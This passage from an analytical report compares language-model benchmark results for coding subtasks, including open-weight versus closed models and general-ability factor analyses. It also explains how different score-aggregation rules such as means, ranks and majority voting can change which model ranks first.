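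Claude may have scored low on recognition because it returned its answers in the wrong form, as two models did in FAUN-Eval. On the Java tasks, which require an exact match, it got only 9% right, while GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model in general, got 38%. The editing gap is smaller but doesn't depend on an exact answer, so it is better evidence of a real difference in ability.

The fourth closed model in the study, Google's PaLM 2 for code, averages 14.2, below the 34B CodeLlama. Closed models in *DependEval* range from 14 to 48 and open ones from 5 to 54, so knowing only that a model is closed does little to narrow down its score.

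*BINMETRIC* tests just two closed models, and neither consistently beats the open-weight ones. GPT-4 is the best of the twelve models at naming algorithms, with 84%, but GPT-3.5 scores 60% and trails four open-weight models. Only 11% of GPT-4's assembly programs compiled, against 68% for the 7B CodeLlama. Shang and colleagues think CodeLlama had probably seen more assembly code in training. If so, the gap comes from the choice of training data rather than from whether the weights are public.

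### Short tasks and long ones

Developers increasingly give agents jobs that take hours, so it matters whether open-weight models lag further behind on long tasks. The most direct evidence is from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test from mid-2026.

The first is a set of 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. The second uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to break into and move through on its own. The range that AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

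| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with the best closed models from 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model from almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model from 5 months earlier | Below a closed model from 7 months earlier, which was not the best of its time |

Both models fall further behind on the long task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them, and notes that you can't tell from a stall alone what caused it. The agent may have lost track of a long plan, or step 12 may have needed a skill it lacked.

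Epoch's attempt to automate its own work suggests the same conclusion. The group gave six models 11 realistic jobs, from graphic design to data analysis. According to Mantell and Stewart, the leading closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model had only one attempt per job.

Newer results complicate this. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports scores of 65.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works through tasks at a command line. The two models are effectively tied on agentic work here, but this is one public benchmark, and open-weight models tend to look strongest on public benchmarks.

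The lag is probably wider on long tasks, but the evidence comes from only a few cyber ranges and 11 office jobs. Nobody seems to have measured the lag on both short and long software tasks with the same models and harness.

### Why openness is not a cause

When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on October 23, people could use it only through its developer's service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The developer published the weights twelve days later, which let others run the model but didn't change its abilities.

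Open-weight models trail on average because their developers tend to have smaller training budgets and less data from users. The companies with the most computing power mostly keep their weights private. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* raises the possibility that closed labs could apply reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A developer whose model mostly runs on other people's machines sees less of that feedback.

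Release dates distort many comparisons too. PaLM 2 probably did badly in *DependEval* mainly because it was an old model by then. Any study that compares a new open-weight model with an older closed one will understate the gap between open and closed models, and the opposite pairing will overstate it.

Finally, a closed model is normally available only through its developer or a few approved partners, but many companies host the same open weights, and they can choose different numerical precision, length limits and default settings. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what the open-weight models can do, because it didn't use the developers' own services for them and made no special effort to improve their performance.

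Open weights do affect performance in one direct way, by letting users retrain the model for a particular job. The best fine-tuned model in SELU, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.755. GPT-4o, which Peña and Herbold only prompted with three examples per question, averaged 0.601. GPT-4o might well have won if it had been fine-tuned too, but the result still shows that a small model can be enough for a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples.

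### Choosing a model for one subtask

Parameter counts are most useful for choosing between two versions of the same model. The larger version usually does better, especially at editing, so the main question is whether the gain justifies the cost. Parameter counts are of very little use for comparing models from different families, because training, model generation and harness can each outweigh a twofold difference in size. Closed models also have no public count to compare.

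Knowing whether models are open or closed is even less useful for comparing two particular models. On SWE Atlas's codebase questions, two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, finished 13 places apart. The distinction is more useful when combined with release dates. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, a new one will probably match a year-old closed model but lose to one released the same week. The risk that it does worse is probably greater on long jobs and private code.

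Even that guess is only about general ability. In *DependEval*, DeepSeek-V3 had the higher average of the two leading models but was weaker at editing. Testing each model on a hundred editing tasks from the buyer's own projects would give its pass rate a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large weakness before the model goes into use.

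## One general ability or several

A single number predicts much of a model's performance across tasks. Models that do well on mathematics also tend to do well on coding, science questions and puzzles. This is the best argument against paying much attention to a model's uneven performance across subtasks.

### Scores that rise and fall together

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test, so the median is only about 0.11 higher when the category is the same. (In describing its method, Epoch AI gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the 0.79 and 0.68, probably by mistake.)

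Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Scores on very different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributed to all of them. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Researchers now study it in language models with the methods psychologists developed for people.

### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis replaces many scores with a few weighted sums. It has three steps:

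1. Put all the benchmarks on one scale, by subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Among the weighted sums that don't correlate with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component, and so on.

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first component is simply their sum and the second is their difference. If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, then

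first component's share of the variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of ten benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the first principal component would explain about 76% of the variance. A large first component therefore follows from the high correlations and is not separate evidence for a general ability.

Even random scores produce components, so researchers use parallel analysis to decide which ones to take seriously. They generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, then keep only the components of the real scores that are larger than those of the random scores.

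Factor analysis is a close relative that treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to the benchmark

The square of a benchmark's loading on a factor is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. A *general factor* is one on which every benchmark has a substantial positive loading. The specific part of a benchmark's variance, which no shared factor accounts for, contains both noise and any skill that the other benchmarks don't measure.

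Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. These are its loadings on the three coding benchmarks and on the benchmarks with the highest and lowest loadings:

| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Variance the factor accounts for |
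|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Self-contained programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks at a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The science questions predict a model's LiveCodeBench score nearly as well as another coding test would. They predict Terminal-Bench scores less well, so a separate skill could matter more there, but some of the 30% of variation they leave unexplained is noise.

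Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, got a similar result from 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. All the correlations were positive, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. Parallel analysis is among the stricter rules, so although it kept only one factor, there may be others that are too small to detect reliably.

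### "Claudiness"

In late 2025, Greg Burnham examined what remains in benchmark scores after the general component is removed. His Epoch AI article, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, analyses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.29 for Aider's coding test and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

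The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer's screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer's screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
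| VPCT | Predicting physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first interpreted this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" After a colleague said the pattern described Claude, Burnham named it "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

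The statistics alone would not justify much confidence in the Claudiness component, because it is borderline in size and Burnham had to estimate many missing scores from similar entries in the data. But the analysis used no information about who made each model, so chance would rarely put one company's models in all of the top five places. The component also fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

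Claudiness is a poor guide to performance on subtasks, though. It separates agentic work from vision and mathematics, and none of its largest weights is on an issue-fixing benchmark. A model with any Claudiness score could be better at writing tests than at finding faults.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the general index behind Epoch's four-month estimate of how far open-weight models trail. It takes the idea of a single ability literally and gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

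predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores at once.

The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams. It needs only some overlap in the benchmarks that models were tested on, so two models with none in common can be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with each. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

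The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

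The single number fits well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variance in the real scores on average, and on those with more than 25 they account for 71%. (These are the scores that the team used to fit the formula, so predictions for new benchmarks would be less accurate.)

Residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, measure the variation that general capability doesn't explain. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

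Epoch AI has since turned such residuals into separate indexes, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability from one field's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical 160-point model, but less well on other things.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this to successive Claude models. Most generations, including recent ones, have a higher index for software engineering than for general capability. Their mathematics index is usually lower than their general capability index, but the gap may be closing, since it is within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The software engineering advantage has lasted through several releases, so it is probably not due to chance.

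The same gain on the index can raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. Five extra points can raise the predicted score from 50% to 74% on ARC-AGI, but only from 50% to 60% on WeirdML.

The software index still can't show whether a model is better at localization or at review, because it combines software benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI requires only two of them. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model built only to find faults could therefore score poorly on the ECI and still be the best choice for that job.

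### How similar models still swap places

The same tasks can show both a dominant general factor and the reversals described in earlier sections, because a correlation depends on how widely the models in the sample differ.

Suppose that a model's true score on each task is the sum of its general ability and a skill specific to that task, and that the two are independent. If general ability has a standard deviation of *G* across models and each specific skill has one of *S*, then the correlation between two tasks is

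r = G² / (G² + S²)

Take a broad sample of models, old and new, with a general spread of 15 points and a specific spread of 5. The correlation is 225/250 = 0.90. Now keep only models of similar general ability, with a spread of 3. The specific skills are as varied as before, but the correlation is 9/34, or about 0.26:

| | Broad sample | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 15 | 3 |
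| Standard deviation of each specific skill | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation between two tasks | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| First component's share, with ten tasks | 91% | 34% |
| Pairs of models that two tasks rank in opposite orders | 14% | 41% |

(The last row assumes that abilities follow a bell curve.)

Someone who analysed the broad sample would conclude that one ability explains nearly all the variation in scores. Among the similar models, though, the best choice for one task is often not the best for another. The example leaves out noise, and noise would lower both correlations further.

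Choices between models are usually closer to the right-hand column, since few people are deciding between a new model and one from three years ago. Published correlations are usually closer to the left-hand column. On the SWE Atlas leaderboard, for example, scores on codebase questions and test writing correlate at 0.91 across systems that score from 8% to 63% on the questions.

Epoch AI lists the same effect as a limitation of its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

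### Comparing models of the same age

Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor's scores. To try to remove this effect, Zhu subtracted from each benchmark score the part that release date predicts and repeated the analysis with three factors. The leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

That is the direction the worked example predicts, but the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes the real progress made by newer models. It suits a buyer comparing models of the same age, but not someone who wants to know why models have improved.

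In a more practical test, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, including Terminal-Bench, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but statistically significant, and it also appeared for most of the other eight benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better than the three factors, but those methods fitted worse overall. One number therefore captures most of the information in these benchmarks, and a few more probably add a little.

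Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed each period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer sees signs of growing specialisation but calls the results provisional. The last group is far too small to support a conclusion, because unrelated scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. The 64% figure is therefore hardly evidence of a general factor, let alone of its decline.

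### Correlations within coding

All these analyses reduce each benchmark to one score. *BenchScope* (2026) instead treats every task in two coding benchmarks as a separate test. In SWE-bench Verified, the first component explains 50.5% of the variance and is almost identical to the overall pass rate. In BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many programming libraries, the first component explains only 16.5%.

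These shares aren't comparable with the 75%, because a result on one task is much noisier than a benchmark average. The smaller components are more informative, since they can reflect real differences between kinds of model. The second component in BigCodeBench holds 3.8% of the variance and separates models built for coding from general-purpose ones. Given one random model of each kind, it puts them in the right order 94% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, a component with about 2% of the variance separates agents that use open-weight models from those that use closed ones.

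The lowest published correlations within coding come from Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*. They identified six common kinds of code completion from records of how developers use completion tools, then wrote 50 tasks of each kind in each of six programming languages. The kinds are not subtasks like localization or review, since the model always fills in missing code, but they make different demands:

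- **API usage:** call a specialised library function correctly.
- **Code purpose:** infer the business rules from the surrounding code.
- **Code and text:** write code from a description, or the reverse.
- **Low context:** complete code with very little around it.
- **Pattern matching:** continue a pattern that the code has established.
- **Syntax:** complete complicated nested structures.

Kumarappan and colleagues tested nine models and calculated correlations across all 54 combinations of model and language. The correlations range from 0.16 to 0.74 and average 0.44. Two components account for about 77% of the variance and three for about 87%, so the team concludes that ability has two to three dimensions rather than one.

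Part of that is likely to be an effect of the languages. Each of the 54 combinations has only 50 tasks per category, which gives a pass rate a standard error of up to 7 points. The API tasks may also happen to be hard in Java and the pattern tasks hard in C++, which would lower the correlation without any model being a specialist. Averaging each model's scores over the six languages removes much of both effects:

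| Pair of categories | 54 combinations of model and language | Nine models, averaged over languages |
|---|---|---|
| API usage and code purpose | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| API usage and pattern matching | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Code purpose and syntax | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Code purpose and code/text | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Low context and syntax | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Code purpose and pattern matching | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| **Average of all 15 pairs** | **0.44** | **0.72** |

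The average of 0.72 is almost the same as Epoch's median for whole benchmarks. With only nine models, each value in the last column is imprecise, but every pair without code purpose now correlates at 0.69 or more. Code purpose correlates strongly with pattern matching and weakly with the other four.

At least one reversal involving code purpose is too large to be chance. Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than GPT-5.5 on code purpose (49.9% to 37.6%) but lower on syntax (29.7% to 51.4%). The gap between the two models changes by 34 percentage points, about six standard errors.

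The output limit, rather than a difference in understanding, may explain this result. The benchmark capped each output at 800 tokens. If GPT-5.5's reasoning used part of that allowance, some of its longer answers would have been incomplete, whereas Llama 4 Maverick doesn't reason before it answers. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5.5's answers about code purpose resemble the reference much less than its answers about syntax do (0.42 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1), while Llama's resemble it about equally on both. Running the same tasks with a higher cap would show whether the limit caused the difference.

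### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Correlations can't show why models that are good at one thing are good at others. Krakauer separates the fact that test scores correlate from the claim that a single capacity causes the correlation. The term "general intelligence" tends to blur the two. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores will also correlate if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

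Burnham describes two possible worlds for language models. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so "general ability" in the worked example could be a real capacity or simply a company's total effort.

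Early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, which fits the deep view. The contingent view fits AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard of open models appears to be a proxy for model size. This is compatible with either view, because a larger model might have more of a single ability or room for more separate ones.

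Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such data if skills transferred freely. But companies might buy it even if it also improved other skills.

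Training experiments provide more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. Fine-tuning small models on one kind of coding task often failed to improve their performance on others, while training a larger model on office work made it better at fixing software. A mix of general and task-specific abilities fits this evidence better than either extreme. Some habits, such as checking one's work, carry over widely, while other skills need their own practice.

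Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, to see whether the results still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data. People also tend to notice a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

If the deep view is mostly right, someone with an unusual codebase has good reason to expect a model with a high general index to do well on a subtask that no benchmark covers. If the contingent view is mostly right, the index is a good guide only to the kinds of work that developers already train models to do.

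## Ways of combining task scores into one number

Anyone who has to pick one model from a table of subtask scores needs a rule for combining them. Each rule assumes something about how far a strength on one task makes up for a weakness on another. When one model leads on every task, the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters a lot when capability profiles are uneven, as with these three invented models (scores in percent):

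| Model | Localization | Editing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 25 |

Six common rules for combining task scores give three different winners. In the formulas, s is a model's score on a task, r is its rank there, w is the task's weight (weights sum to 1), n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
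|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | **53.3** | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| Weighted mean, with weights of 10%, 60% and 30% | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 48.0 | 47.5 | **50.7** |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 37.8 | **47.9** | 45.3 |
| Minimum | lowest s | 10 | **40** | 25 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 2.00 | 2.33 | **1.67** |
| Mean win rate | comparisons won / (n(m − 1)) | 50% | 33% | **67%** |

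A seventh rule, the fitted capability scale, needs more information than this table holds.

### How far a strength can offset a weakness

In the arithmetic mean, a point counts the same on every task, so a high score on one task can fully offset a low score on another. Even if Model A scored 0 on testing, its mean would be 50 and it would still rank first. Using the mean assumes that the scores share a scale and that the user would accept losing a point on testing to gain one on localization.

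A weighted mean changes how many points on one task offset a point on another. With the weights in the table, one point of editing offsets two points of testing. High scores on some tasks can still fully offset a low score on another, and the weights can determine which model ranks first. If localization and editing count equally, A leads until testing's share of the total weight reaches about 43%, after which B leads. Using equal weights is also a choice, though people often make it without noticing.

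Grouping tasks also sets their weights. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* sorted 40 datasets into 16 groups and counted each group equally, so a dataset alone in its group counted for more than one that shared a group. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) resampled the datasets to see how often neighbouring models at the top would swap places. The models swapped 22% of the time with the grouping and 14% when every dataset counted separately.

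The geometric mean depends on proportional changes. Raising A's testing score from 10 to 11 helps A as much as raising its localization score from 90 to 99, because both are 10% increases. It suits jobs where every step has to succeed, because it ranks models in the same order as the product of their success rates on each step. The minimum is a model's lowest score, so higher scores on other tasks can't offset it.

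Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of a single formula, the generalised mean:

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Lowering p makes weak scores count for more. For a small gain, a point of testing is worth (localization score / testing score)^(1 − p) points of localization, which for model A is 9^(1 − p):

| p | Name | Localization points that one testing point is worth to A | Testing score at which A draws level with B |
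|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 1 | None, A is always ahead |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 9 | 20.4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 81 | 28.2 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | No limit | 40 |

Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives B 48, C 45 and A 38. The method cut GPT-5's overall score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7% when applied to published scores for ten cognitive abilities. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, but percentages from unrelated scales can easily agree by accident.

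Zeros cause a bigger problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a perfect score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would give about 40%, so the result depends heavily on an unmeasured constant.

All the stricter rules also penalize a low score as if the model were weak, though the test may only be hard. In Fourati's second example, which uses 17 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5% on a set of very hard contest problems and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. Under the geometric mean, that half-point difference counts as much as a rise from 38% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

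### Ranks and win rates

Mean rank doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores. Model A leads C by 30 points on localization and C leads A by 2 points on editing, but each lead counts as one place, so they offset each other. The 2-point lead decides the winner, because if A had scored 63 on editing, its mean rank would be 1.67 and C's would be 2.00. On a test of 90 tasks, a 2-point gap is about two tasks, so chance could easily reverse it. A's testing score could also fall from 10 to 0 without changing any model's rank.

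The mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks and opponents. It always gives the same order as mean rank, because without ties

win rate = (m − mean rank) / (m − 1)

The best argument for ranks is that they don't depend on units. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, point out that multiplying one task's scores by a large number lets that task dominate an average but leaves every rank unchanged. They also simulated 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the systems on some of them. Reversing two to five tasks badly distorted the average, while their best rank-based method was distorted as much only when 10 or 11 were reversed. The simulation favours ranks, though, because the reversed tasks usually had a wider spread of scores than the others.

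Colombo and colleagues would ideally use the *Kemeny consensus*, the order that contradicts the fewest task-by-task comparisons. For the three invented models, this order is C, A, B, which contradicts three of the nine comparisons. Finding it soon becomes impractical as the number of models grows, so they add up each model's ranks instead. This approximation, called the Borda count, gives the same order as mean rank.

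The rank-based method and the average mostly agreed on real leaderboards. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, the same three of 105 systems led under both methods. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the third-best system by average came sixth by ranks. Adding or removing tasks changed the rank-based order less than the order by average.

### How a new model can reverse two others

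Ranks have a weakness that averages of raw scores don't. Suppose model X beats model Y on three tasks out of five, and someone then adds a third model, Z:

| Models compared | Order on three tasks | Order on the other two | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X, Y | Y, X | X 3, Y 2 |
| X, Y and Z | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | Y 7, X 6, Z 2 |

Y overtakes X, although neither model has changed and X still beats Y on three tasks. Y beats Z on all five tasks while X beats Z on only three, so Y gains more wins. The shortcut of adding up ranks causes this reversal. The true Kemeny consensus would keep X in front, because the order X, Y, Z contradicts four comparisons and Y, X, Z contradicts five.

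This happened at the top of HELM, which ranked models by mean win rate. Perlitz and colleagues found that its two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the table included a smaller model, Cohere Medium. They expect such cases to be normal, because companies release the same model in several sizes, and the largest version tends to beat its siblings on everything. A developer could even exploit this. With four models like Z in the table, Y's win rate would be 88%, while X's would stay at 60%. (HELM doesn't always use win rates. Its Arabic leaderboard of December 2025, described by Stanford CRFM, reports mean scores.)

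How often adding a system changes the order of the others depends on the rule for combining scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two random systems from GLUE and added others one at a time, up to 30. The existing order changed about 8 times on average under the Borda count and about 3 times under Copeland's rule, which ranks a system by how many others it beats on a majority of tasks, minus how many beat it. The order never changed under the arithmetic or geometric mean, because adding a system doesn't affect the others' averages.

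The choice of rule also affected the human baseline on GLUE, which ranked up to 13 places higher than under the ordinary average, depending on the method.

### Arrow's theorem

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain why no cleverer use of ranks can remove the problem entirely. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, which lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models, no method that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

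- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every task puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y.

Win rates violate the last condition. The theorem does not apply to an average of raw scores, which uses more than ranks, but averaging requires scores that are comparable across tasks.

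Zhang and Hardt also measured a trade-off between diversity and stability. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank models differently, and sensitive if changes that should be irrelevant can alter the overall ranking. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 across benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 across those that use win rates. If that holds for software engineering, a suite whose subtasks measure different abilities will have a less stable overall ranking than one whose subtasks are nearly the same.

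The 0.96 is less striking than it looks. For averages, the "irrelevant" change was to replace some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. An algorithm then searched for the weights that would change the ranking most, and it could cut some tasks' weight by up to about 99%. When tasks rank models differently, changes that large are bound to alter the overall order. But even when no task could lose more than half its weight, at least one model on a leaderboard of 100 open models moved by about 45 places.

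Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so the theorem's first condition is too strict. They recommend comparing models in pairs by majority vote, where X ranks above Y if more criteria favour X. X beats both Y and Z by three tasks to two, so X stays first when Z is added. Among the invented models, C beats both A and B.

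However, majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on accuracy, speed and answer length, using one set of logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three criteria.

They prove that circles can't occur under certain conditions. For an odd number of criteria, one such condition is that the models can be ordered, say from small to large, so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. They also checked nearly 199,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects from HELM. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings.

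That 94% is probably too optimistic for subtasks. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy, which tend to rank models similarly, and most of the model sets had only three to five members. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share was 81%. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues advise looking for one model that beats all the others, and reporting a shortlist if there isn't one. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking and 21 more gave a clear winner.

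The eight models that ran on the minimal harness in SWE Atlas give a small test with real subtasks. Majority voting across codebase questions, test writing and refactoring produces no circles. It puts Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on top, in that order, as do the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and mean rank. The rules disagree further down, where Gemini 3 Flash is good at tests and poor at the rest:

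| Rule | Gemini 3 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Geometric mean | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Tasks won against the other | 1 | 2 |

### Fitted capability scales

A fitted scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index seems very different from an average, but with a complete table it can come to nearly the same thing. Under maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method in educational testing, models end up in the order of

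slope₁ × s₁ + … + slopeₙ × sₙ

This is a weighted mean that weights each test by its fitted slope, so strengths can again fully offset weaknesses. A would come first if the three tests had equal slopes, but B would come first if testing's slope were more than 1.5 times that of the other two. A test's slope reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, which may have little to do with how much a user needs the task.

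Combining task scores into one number implicitly assumes that a single ability explains all of them. Model A fits this assumption badly, and its combined score doesn't show that it has trouble with tests.

The Bradley–Terry method estimates each model's strength from head-to-head wins instead of scores, so adding a new model can change the existing order here too. *Better than Average* (2021) gives an example with three test items. One system scores 1, 2 and 3, and another scores 2, 3 and 1, so the second wins two items out of three. If a third system scores 3, 1 and 2, each system beats one of the others and loses to the other, and all three come out equally strong. (The paper prints the new scores as 3, 2 and 1, which would not produce the tie.) The paper found no such case in real data with more than ten test items.

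### Averaging different scales and spreads

The most obvious mistake is to average a score that runs from 0 to 1 with one that runs from 0 to 100. A subtler one is to average scores that share a scale but have very different spreads.

In FAUN-Eval, all three scores run from 0 to 1, but the ten models' question-answering scores span only 0.045, while their localization scores span 0.65. In a plain average, moving from last place to first on question answering would raise a model's score no more than finding 14 extra files out of 300 in localization. The average would therefore mostly rank models by localization, including the zeros for models that added explanations to their answers.

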